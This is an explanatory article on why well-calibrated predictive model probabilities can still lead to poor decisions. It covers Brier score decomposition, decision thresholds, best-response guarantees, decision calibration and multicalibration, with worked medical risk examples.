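# When Well-Calibrated AI Probabilities Still Lead to Bad Decisions

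## Calibrated probabilities and how a decision uses them

Probability forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 20% of the days for which it forecast a 20% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days for which it forecast 70%, and so on. The same check applies to an AI model that estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, or that a patient will develop heart disease in the next ten years.

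People mostly want these probabilities so they can act on them. Calibration makes a probability safe to act on in the limited sense that someone who knows nothing else about a case can do no better than to take it at face value. But calibrated probabilities can still lead to bad decisions, and miscalibrated ones can lead to good decisions. Explaining how requires a way to measure forecasts and a rule for turning a forecast into an action.

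### Forecasts and frequencies

Take an invented model that sorts 1,000 patients into three risk groups.

| Forecast risk | Patients | Patients with the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The first and last columns agree in every group, so the model is calibrated. The 15% in the bottom row is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. Calibration describes groups of cases, so one patient in the 5% group who turns out to be ill doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The forecast implies that 30 patients in that group will be ill.

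A reliability diagram plots this table, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the model overestimates risk. Most real models give nearly every case a different forecast (12.3%, 12.7%), so an analyst has to group neighbouring forecasts into bins to calculate the observed shares. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams.

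Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between forecast and observed share, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The model above has an ECE of zero. Suppose a second model puts the same patients in the same groups but gives forecasts that are too extreme, at 1%, 20% and 90%. Its gaps are 4, 0 and 30 percentage points, and its ECE is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.4 points. ECE depends on the number and width of the bins the analyst picks, as Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin, so a low ECE is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks.

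### Telling cases apart

A forecaster can easily be calibrated by giving all 1,000 patients the base rate, 15%. This matches the observed share perfectly but doesn't help a doctor identify who is ill. Simeone uses this same case to separate calibration from informativeness, which is how far a calibrated forecast's probabilities for high-risk and low-risk cases differ from the average.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The flat 15% forecast has an AUC of 0.5. The three-group model and its exaggerated version both have 0.78, because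 the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then steer even women at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery.

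Something close to this happens with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had checked on two million patients. The AUCs were 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, so the two models rank patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

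Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau gave forecasters a score that responds to both properties, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into parts in 1973, and the algebra is short. In a group with forecast p, where the event happens in a share q of cases, the average squared error is

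q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right disappears when the forecast is correct for the group. The second is the error that remains even then, and it is small only if q is near 0 or 1. Averaged over all groups, and with b for the base rate, the second term equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of q. Hence

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b),

where calibration error is the average of (p − q)² and resolution is the average of (q − b)². (The literature calls the first of these "reliability", which is confusing, since a high value is bad.) The last part depends only on how common the event is. It is also the score of the flat forecast, so, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) puts it, a useful forecast needs more resolution than calibration error.

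In the invented example, b(1 − b) is 0.1275. The three-group model has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.027, so its Brier score is 0.1005. The exaggerated version has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.010, so its score is about 0.1105, which is still better than the perfectly calibrated flat forecast's 0.1275.

Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores whether forecasts are higher for events than for non-events. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who assigns 0 to every event and 1 to every non-event. These forecasts have the highest possible resolution, and all of their error is counted as calibration error.

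### The decision threshold

None of these measures contains any information about what is at stake. That enters through two costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning an intervention in a case without the event, and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p being above

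t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This t is the decision threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it to medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Their sequel, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of testing before choosing whether to treat, and so derives two thresholds. In machine learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, computed from the probabilities.

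Suppose a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. The cut-off t is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now take 1,000 cases, all with a calibrated probability of 15%. The event will happen in about 150 of them. Acting on every case produces 850 false alarms, at a total cost of 850. Acting on none produces 150 misses, at a total cost of 1,350. Many programs could be left at a default cut-off of 50%, which is right only when the two errors cost the same. Such a program would act on none of these cases, and its total cost would be 500 higher than if it had acted on all of them, even though every probability was calibrated.

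Acting on all 1,000 is the better policy even though 850 of the interventions turn out to be unnecessary. In judging how people or programs use a forecast, a decision is bad if its expected consequences were worse than those of an alternative available at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Given these costs, a doctor is right to treat a patient at 15%, even though the patient usually turns out not to have needed it.

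Applying the same costs to the three invented forecasts gives the following.

| Forecast | ECE (points) | AUC | Brier score | Cost, acting above 10% | Cost, acting above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1275 | 850 | 1,350 |
| 5%, 20% or 60% | 0 | 0.78 | 0.1005 | 550 | 850 |
| 1%, 20% or 90% | 5.4 | 0.78 | 0.1105 | 550 | 850 |

With the correct threshold of 10%, the calibrated three-group model costs 300 less than treating everyone. With a 50% threshold, its cost rises to 850, the same as treating everyone. The exaggerated model does as well as the calibrated one at 10%, because its errors happen not to move any group across that threshold. If a false alarm cost much less and the threshold were 3%, the exaggerated model would leave untreated 600 patients whose true risk was 5%, whereas the calibrated model would treat them.

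Real costs are messier than 9 and 1. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give all four outcomes a cost:

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN),

where C_TP and C_TN are the costs of a correct intervention and a correct decision to hold back. For ADNEX they count deaths and severe illness per 100 patients: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for unneeded surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The threshold comes to 5/85, about 6%. At that cut-off the model misses 2 of every 100 cancers. At 31%, the cut-off that minimises the total number of errors in their data, it misses 12, and at 50% it misses 24. The lower cut-off has a price, of course. At 6% the model flags 39 of every 100 women without cancer, against 10 at a cut-off of 50%.

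Minimising the number of errors treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad. Machine-learning researchers often evaluate classifiers this way. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers evaluating binary classifiers reported accuracy, the share of correct answers. Brier scores were rare. They also prove that the expected loss from acting on a calibrated model is lowest when the cut-off equals the threshold implied by how bad each kind of error is, and that accuracy measures this loss only when both kinds are equally bad.

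The Brier score amounts to an equally weighted average of the expected loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so a good score can hide a poor result at the one threshold a decision-maker needs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves this with two imaginary systems for spotting cancerous blood cells. System A gives a sixth of the images a probability of 0%, two thirds 50%, and a sixth 100%. System B gives half of them about 21% and the other half about 79%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a base rate of 50%, and both have a resolution of exactly 1/12, so their Brier scores are equal.

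The two systems are not equally useful. If a needed intervention counts as a gain of 1 − t and an unneeded one as a loss of t, then at a threshold of 25% System A is worth 0.292 per image and System B 0.269. System A does better because it identifies some images that certainly need no intervention, whereas System B's low group, at 21%, is so close to the threshold that not intervening on it gains little. At a threshold of 50%, System B is worth more, at 0.144 against 0.083, because two thirds of System A's images lie exactly on the threshold, where its forecasts don't help decide whether to intervene. No single score for the forecasts could therefore have settled which system to buy. That decision requires a measure tied to the threshold, such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at the ratio the threshold implies.

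### From the probability to its consequences

Several steps lie between a calibrated probability and what happens to someone, and any of them can go wrong even if the calibration is perfect.

Before a probability can guide a decision, someone has to judge how bad each kind of error would be, and reasonable people differ. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% when asked about surgery guided by ADNEX.

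A forecast can also be calibrated for a group but wrong for everyone in it. The 300 patients given a 20% risk in the invented example might consist of 150 younger people whose risk is 5% and 150 older people whose risk is 35%. With a threshold of 10%, the younger half would get an intervention they should not have.

The person reading the probability may also misunderstand it, ignore it, or have information that the model lacks. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, stresses in a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that calibration is enough for good decisions only if the decision-maker has no information beyond the prediction. Hospitals keep a doctor involved because they expect the doctor to have additional information.

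The outcome a model predicts also matters. Even if a model's forecasts of next year's medical bills are perfectly calibrated, a hospital that uses them to find its sickest patients is acting on the wrong quantity.

Finally, the simple threshold assumes that the intervention works. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's rule to treatments that sometimes fail, which makes the threshold depend on the chance of success. Acting on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can stay well calibrated after a hospital starts using it and still leave patients worse off.

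## What mathematics says calibration guarantees

If a probability is calibrated, someone who takes it at face value and picks the action with the highest expected payoff (the best response) will do at least as well, on average, as with any other rule that uses the probability alone. This guarantee holds whatever the decision-maker's payoffs are. One such rule is to ignore the probability and treat every case alike, so acting on a calibrated forecast in this way can't be worse on average than having no forecast.

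### The best-response theorem

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves this for every possible payoff. The payoff from action a is u(a, y), where the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. There can be any number of actions. The proof takes three steps.

1. Put all cases with the same stated probability v into one group. A rule that uses only the stated probability can't tell these cases apart, so it has to pick one action for the whole group.
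2. If the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in a share v of the group. Action a therefore earns an average of v × u(a, 1) + (1 − v) × u(a, 0).
3. The best response to v is by definition the action that makes this sum largest. So no rule beats it in this group, and as the same goes for every group, no rule beats it overall.

Only calibrated forecasts give this guarantee for every payoff. Suppose the event happens in 25% of the cases given a 40% forecast. Anyone who acts at probabilities above 30% will act on those cases but would do better not to. Whenever the stated probability differs from the actual share, some decision threshold lies between them. Gopalan and Hu's proof uses a different payoff, 1 − (a − y)², where a is a number the decision-maker chooses between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who trusts the forecast chooses the stated probability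 v, but choosing the actual share q would give the highest average payoff. Choosing v instead lowers that average by exactly (v − q)². This loss is zero in every group of cases with the same forecast only if the forecasts are calibrated.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the best-response result "no regrets" and pair it with "no surprises", which means that the average loss people calculate in advance from calibrated forecasts equals the average loss they later suffer. This is useful to anyone who has to plan before the outcomes are known, including those who never learn them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, give the example of a hospital that can't follow up on all of its patients.

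### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on more than calibration.

- The decision-maker knows nothing about a case except its stated probability.
- They know their own payoffs, and they really do choose the best response.
- The payoff depends only on the action and on the event that the model predicts. It doesn't depend on who the person is, or on some other outcome.
- The action doesn't change whether the event happens.
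- Payoffs add up across cases, and the decision-maker wants the highest average. A ward with ten free beds breaks this, because admitting one patient can mean turning away another.
- The forecasts are exactly calibrated, and they are calibrated for the cases at hand as well as for the older cases on which someone checked them.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that nearly all research on calibration and decisions assumes people care about averages. The guarantee itself holds only on average, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading such results as promises about individual decisions.

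### One population, three forecasts

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. For example, suppose the base rate among 1,000 people is 20% and the threshold for intervening is 30%. At that threshold, each false positive offsets 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, of the benefit of a true positive. Three models give the following results.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Net true positives at a 30% threshold | At a 50% threshold |
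|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5% for one half, 35% for the other | Yes | 36 | 0 |
| 1% and 90% for the same halves | No | 36 | −150 |

Like the flat 15% forecast earlier, the 20% forecast is calibrated but useless, because it gives everyone the same probability and so can't help decide whom to intervene on. The theorem still holds. The best response to the forecast is to intervene on no one, and that is the best available rule, since intervening on everyone would score 200 − 800 × 3/7, or about −143.

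The second model separates people whose true risk is 5% from those at 35%. Intervening on the higher-risk half reaches 175 of the 200 people who will have the event, along with 325 who won't, and 175 − 325 × 3/7 is about 36.

With forecasts of 1% and 90%, the third model has a very poor ECE of 29.5 percentage points. But its errors move nobody across the 30% threshold, so it scores the same 36. Calibration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good decision at a given threshold. The errors do change the decision at a threshold of 50%, where each false positive cancels one true positive. The third model still selects the upper half and scores 175 − 325 = −150, whereas anyone using the calibrated split would correctly select nobody.

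Even at a 30% threshold, the third model does not meet the guarantee of no surprises. A manager who believed the 90% would expect 450 true positives and 50 false ones, for a net gain of about 429, but the actual gain is 36. The decisions are right, but someone deciding how much to pay for the model would greatly overestimate its value.

Gopalan and Hu's formula covers all of these cases. The average payoff from best-responding to a forecast equals the payoff from best-responding to its corrected version, minus a loss due to miscalibration. The corrected version replaces each stated probability with how often the event actually happened when that probability was given, and its payoff measures how much useful information the forecast contains. At 30%, the flat forecast's payoff is 0 − 0 = 0 and the exaggerated forecast's is 36 − 0 = 36. At 50%, the exaggerated forecast's payoff is 0 − 150 =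 −150. The formula splits any payoff in the way Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score into resolution and calibration error.

### More and less informative forecasts

Information source A is more informative than source B, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if someone who has A could reproduce B by discarding detail or adding random noise. Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this is true exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, does at least as well with A as with B.

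The calibrated models above fit this ordering. Someone with the 5% and 35% forecasts can recover the flat 20% by ignoring which half each person is in, so nobody could do better with the flat forecast than with the detailed ones. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best action's expected payoff follows the highest line at each point. The average of this curve's heights at 5% and 35% can't be less than its height at 20%. The two are equal for a person whose threshold is 3% or 50%, who takes the same action at 5%, 20% and 35% and so gains nothing from the extra detail.

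Many pairs of forecasts can't be ranked by Blackwell's ordering. Each of the two imaginary blood-cell systems described earlier beats the other at some threshold, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense. In another post on Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman gives a more extreme example, where the outcome has two parts. One model predicts the first part perfectly but provides no information about the second, and the other model does the opposite. They are equally well calibrated, and which one is better depends entirely on the decision. She adds that this can cause problems in practice, because developers usually choose a model's training objective without a particular decision in mind, and information the model didn't retain is hard to recover later.

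### Calibrated models that disagree about one person

Models that can't be ranked often disagree about individuals, even when their overall results are identical. Suppose the 1,000 people fall into four equal groups, and two developers build models from different data. One model uses only people's ages, and the other uses only whether they smoke.

| Group | People | Actual risk | Age model | Smoking model |
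|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | 250 | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| Older non-smokers | 250 | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| Younger smokers | 250 | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Younger non-smokers | 250 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The average risk is 35% among the 500 older people and also among the 500 smokers. The models have the same AUC, the same Brier score and the same gain of 36 net true positives at a 30% threshold. But they lead to different recommendations for half the population, including every older non-smoker. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about weather forecasts. One calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30% without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

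Checking each model separately against outcomes would never reveal which one is right about an older non-smoker. Checking the cases on which they disagree would, since the event happens in only 5% of them. Someone who saw both forecasts would intervene only on the older smokers, for a gain of 162.5 − 87.5 × 3/7, or 125 net true positives. This doesn't contradict the best-response theorem, which only compares rules that use one model's forecast. But a doctor who has the age model and also knows who smokes would be wrong to follow its 35% in every case.

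Adjusting two models until they agree can make decisions worse, as Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) prove in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*. They examine Reconcile, a 2023 procedure that finds the cases where two models differ and corrects the predictions until both models are more accurate and nearly always agree. The numbers in their counterexample can be applied to a group of patients, half certain to be healthy and half certain to be ill, whom a doctor treats if their predicted risk of illness is above 50%. Model 1 gives the healthy patients a risk of 40% and the ill ones 20%, so a doctor using it treats nobody and is wrong about the ill half. Model 2 gives them 60% and 40%, so a doctor using it treats only the healthy and is wrong about everyone. Model 2 still has the better Brier score, 0.36 against 0.40, and Reconcile can change Model 1 to match it.

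Neither of these models is calibrated, so the example shows the limits of accuracy and agreement but does not contradict the best-response theorem. Du and colleagues address this by checking the adjusted models against the decisions people will make with them, as well as against each other.

### When calibration is only approximate

No real model is exactly calibrated, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens. In 2024, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by how much payoff it can cause a decision-maker to lose. Their measure, the calibration decision loss, considers all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is the largest possible gap in expected payoff between acting as if the forecasts were the true probabilities and following the best rule based on the same forecasts. Gopalan and Hu show that this loss is at most twice the ECE (here in its ideal form, without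 bins) and at least the square of the ECE.

With an ECE of 5 percentage points, the worst loss could be anywhere from about 0.0025 up to 0.10, and models exist near both ends.

In a bad case, a model predicts 50% for every case when the event happens in 55% of them. Someone who relies on the model and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one has no reason to prefer "yes" or "no". If they always guess "no", they will be right 45% of the time, but they would have been right 55% of the time by guessing "yes".

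In a favorable case, a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and every one is 5 points too high. For any given threshold, only the forecasts within 5 points above it lead to the wrong action. That is about one case in twenty, and each mistake does little harm because the true risk is close to the threshold. The error is therefore almost harmless: no decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose more than about 0.0026 on average. The same average error would be 40 times as harmful if all the forecasts were at a decision-maker's threshold.

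People who expect some miscalibration can also adjust the threshold at which they act. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) recommends the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, which is the most they could lose compared with using the best threshold in hindsight. Its example is a treatment with a threshold of 5%, for which the benefit of treating an ill patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one. Miscalibration can make it unclear whether a patient with a predicted risk of 4% should get the treatment.

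Whether to treat depends on how wrong the 4% could be. If the error is at most 2 points, the true risk is between 2% and 6%. The loss from wrongly treating is then at most 0.6 per patient (in units of the harm to a healthy patient), and the loss from wrongly not treating is at most 0.2, so not treating is safer. If the error could be 10 points, the true risk is between 0% and 14%. The loss from treating is then at most 1, because risk can't go below zero, but the loss from not treating could reach 1.8, so treating is safer. Rothblum and Yona derive general formulas for the best threshold, and find realistic cases in data on traumatic brain injury where the shifted threshold gives better results than the standard one.

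### Calibration for the decision at hand

Full calibration protects every user, whatever their payoffs, which is more than most users need. Several researchers have asked how much calibration a particular kind of decision requires.

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts that give a probability distribution for a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. These forecasts usually count as calibrated if 10% of stays turn out shorter than the forecast's 10th percentile, 50% shorter than its median, and so on. A model can meet this standard while overestimating the stays of half the patients and underestimating those of the other half. A hospital that books a new patient whenever a current one is forecast to probably leave within three days would then misjudge how often its bookings will go wrong.

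Threshold calibration closes this gap. For any cut-off, such as three days, and any probability, such as 80%, it divides patients into those whose forecast chance of leaving by the cut-off is at most that probability and those whose chance is higher. The forecasts must be calibrated in the usual sense within each group. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for correctly predicting the average loss of every such threshold decision. Their algorithm finds the split with the largest error, recalibrates the forecasts on each side of it, and repeats. This makes the predicted losses accurate on average, but it doesn't ensure that the decisions are good. A model that gave every patient the same distribution, that of all patients together, would also be threshold-calibrated.

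Calibration is harder to check when a model chooses between many classes. A skin-lesion model might give a probability for each of seven diseases. Even if it rounded each probability to the nearest 10%, it could produce 8,008 different forecasts. Full calibration would require that, for every forecast, the patients who receive it have the seven diseases in the proportions it predicts. The data needed to check this grow exponentially with the number of classes, so developers often check only the probability of the most likely class. Zhao and colleagues show that this weaker check protects only users who choose between naming a class and answering "I don't know".

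Their alternative, decision calibration, ignores errors that wouldn't affect a given set of decisions. A version that Kiyani and colleagues use requires one check for each action. Among the cases where that action is the best response, the average forecast must match the average outcome. A treatment with a single threshold needs only two checks, one above the threshold and one below. If the decisions involve a limited number of actions, the data required grow only polynomially with the number of classes and actions. Zhao and colleagues' recalibration method led to better decisions than existing methods on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

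Forecasts can meet this weak condition and still lead to mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 30% and two groups of equal size have forecasts of 40% and 60% but actual shares of 20% and 80%. The average forecast and the average actual share are both 50%, so the forecasts pass. Both forecasts are above the threshold, so the best response is to act on both groups, which is wrong for the group at 20%. However, someone who knows only that the forecasts passed can't tell this, because the errors could run the other way. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for someone in this position, no rule based on the forecasts has a better worst case than the best response. The advice is still to use the best response if the forecasts also meet further calibration conditions.

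When forecasts fall short of decision calibration, the most cautious rule, meaning the one with the best worst case, can be quite different. Suppose a hospital knows only that its forecasts are right on average within certain ranges. If the forecasts between 20% and 50% average 35%, and the treatment threshold is 30%, the most cautious rule is to treat everyone in that range, including a patient with a 22% forecast. If the hospital knows only that its forecasts are right on average overall, the most cautious rule is to ignore them and act on the base rate.

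This is a very pessimistic way to decide, and Kiyani and colleagues tested how well it performs. They trained small neural networks to predict bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. Such training almost automatically makes the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts, and they derived a cautious rule from that property. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule scored slightly lower than the best response, 0.463 against 0.474 for the bicycles and 0.207 against 0.216 for the houses. When they changed the outcomes to hurt the best response as much as that property allowed, the cautious rule scored higher, 0.412 against 0.393 and 0.166 against 0.155. Because they constructed these bad cases deliberately, the gains show how much the cautious rule helps in such cases but not how often they occur.

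### Estimating the guarantee from data

All of these results assume the degree of calibration is known. In practice someone has to estimate it from a sample, and this is impossible for the strongest guarantee.

In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that no measure can both cap the loss from best-responding, for every payoff, and shrink towards zero on growing samples from a calibrated model. Their example is a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample of any size, practically every forecast is unique. If only one case has a forecast of 41.37%, the observed share for that forecast is either 0% or 100%. With the squared payoff from the best-response proof, the apparent loss from trusting the model is therefore always at least 1/9, even though the true loss is zero. A measure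 that caps this apparent loss can't shrink towards zero, however large the sample.

Another measure, the distance from calibration, is easier to estimate. It is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them calibrated. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small distance offers decision-makers no protection. In its example, the event happens in 75% of cases. A model gives slightly less than 75% whenever the event is going to happen and slightly more whenever it isn't. Changing every forecast to 75% would make the model calibrated, so the distance is tiny. Yet a person who acts only on forecasts of at least 75% would act whenever the event isn't going to happen and never when it is.

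Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which is the largest gap, over all ranges of forecasts, between the number of events the forecasts imply and the number that occurred, as a share of all cases. For the model with forecasts of 1% and 90%, the 90% forecasts imply 450 events but 175 occurred, so the error is 275 per 1,000. Analysts can estimate this error reliably. In a two-action decision, the loss from best-responding to the forecasts is at most twice the error, compared with any monotone rule, meaning a rule that never acts at a lower forecast while holding back at a higher one. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone rules by pointing out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

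Theory also supports the restriction to monotone rules. Gopalan and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss for monotone adjustments, but not for smooth ones. They also study isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that sorts cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecasts has the lower observed share. They prove that, given enough data, it does as well as any monotone adjustment for every decision-maker at once, so a developer can recalibrate without knowing how much each kind of mistake harms users. By contrast, Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which Platt scaling, a popular method that fits an S-shaped curve to the forecasts, has a large cutoff error however much data it gets.

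Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone adjustments detect only a general bias upwards or downwards, and miss overconfidence. This seems too strong, since changing 1% to 5% and 90% to 35% is a monotone adjustment that corrects a badly overconfident model. Monotone adjustments can't fix a model that ranks cases wrongly, so that cases with a higher forecast sometimes have a lower actual risk.

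Their solution keeps the same set of rival rules but changes how people use the forecast. The user rounds it to a grid, say to the nearest few percent, and then takes the action that would be best if the rounded figure were the true probability. Each grid point then covers many cases, which makes the observed share of outcomes there informative. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, is the decision loss after rounding, with the grid chosen so that the rounding error and the measured loss are about equal. If the measure is α, someone who rounds in this way loses at most 4α compared with any policy of swapping one action for another in hindsight, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the estimate ten times more precise takes 100 times as many cases, compared with 1,000 times as many for binned ECE, which has a similar guarantee.

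In simulations with samples of 1,000 cases, the new measure had the smallest standard deviation in three of four settings, partly because its values are also smaller. In one setting, the new measure was 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, while binned ECE was 0.117 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so binned ECE varied less relative to its size. When the researchers inverted the forecasts, so that the best correction was no longer monotone, cutoff calibration error stopped tracking the loss users would suffer. The new measure still tracked that loss moderately well, and ECE tracked it closely.

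## Miscalibration within groups and the multicalibration remedy

A calibrated forecast can be wrong for everyone who gets it, and the resulting harm depends on the decision threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 20% risk. This is right on average, but the event will happen to 10% of one half and 30% of the other.

| Threshold | Best response to the 20% forecast | Net true positives | Net true positives from treating only the 30% half |
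|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Treat everyone | 59 | 88 |
| 25% | Treat no one | 0 | 33 |

A doctor who relies on the forecast will treat the low-risk half needlessly if the treatment threshold is 15%, and will leave the high-risk half untreated if it is 25%. A doctor who can tell the two halves apart can make better decisions at either threshold.

A reliability diagram for all 1,000 people can't show this problem, because the errors cancel. Someone has to check the halves separately, and in real data there are very many ways to divide people.

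### Calibration within many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard called multicalibration, under which forecasts have to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap. If C is the collection and α is a tolerance such as 0.02, forecasts are α-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every forecast value v,

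| (average true probability among members of S with forecast v) − v | ≤ α.

The check can leave out up to a share α of each group, because some forecasts will go to only a few of its members. It averages the error for each forecast value over the people who received that forecast. If it instead measured errors as a share of the whole population, a model could pass by using a huge number of different forecasts, each for very few people.

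The protection multicalibration offers depends on C, the collection of groups it covers. If C contains only the whole population, multicalibration is just ordinary calibration. If every individual counts as a group, the model has to know each person's true risk, which cannot be learned from any sample. Jessica Hullman describes multicalibration as a way of interpolating between these extremes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest including every group that a simple computation can pick out, for instance by combining four attributes or using a small decision tree. An auditor who looks for a group that did better than forecast after the outcomes are known may find one whose members were just lucky, so they require calibration only for groups that someone could have identified from the data beforehand. A group could even consist of the cases in which a doctor already feels confident.

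### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes forecasts multicalibrated.

1. Start with any forecasts, such as 50% for everyone, and divide the scale from 0% to 100% into narrow ranges.
2. Pick a group and a range, and find the group's members whose forecasts fall in that range. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average forecast with the share who had the event. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift all of their forecasts by the gap.
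4. Repeat until no group and range has a large gap. Then replace the forecasts in each range with their average.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, older smokers had a risk of 65% and everyone else had a risk of 5%. Suppose C contains four groups (older people, younger people, smokers and non-smokers) and the algorithm starts from the base rate of 20%.

| Correction | Older smokers | Older non-smokers | Younger smokers | Younger non-smokers | Average squared distance from true risk |
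|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.0675 |
| Older people at 20% | 35% | 35% | 20% | 20% | 0.0563 |
| Younger people at 20% | 35% | 35% | 5% | 5% | 0.0450 |
| Smokers at 35% | 65% | 35% | 5% | 5% | 0.0225 |
| Non-smokers at 35% | 65% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The algorithm ends up with the right risk for older smokers even though they weren't on the list of groups. By the third correction, the only smokers with a 35% forecast are the older ones, so checking smokers by forecast range is enough to isolate them.

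Multicalibration doesn't always correct errors within groups. Suppose instead that older smokers and younger non-smokers have a risk of 35%, the other two combinations have a risk of 5%, and all four combinations are equally common. The average risk is 20% among older people, younger people, smokers and non-smokers alike. A flat 20% forecast is perfectly multicalibrated on all four groups, but it is 15 percentage points off for every person.

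The last column of the table shows why the algorithm has to stop. Shifting the predictions for a share s of the population by a gap δ lowers their average squared distance from the true risks by sδ². The first correction moves half the people by 0.15, so it removes 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011. The algorithm ignores small gaps and tiny sets of people, so each correction removes at least some minimum amount. Since the distance can't go below zero, the number of corrections is limited, though it can be large. If the ranges are as wide as the tolerance α, the upper limit is proportional to 1/(α⁴γ), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population, so halving the tolerance raises the limit sixteenfold.

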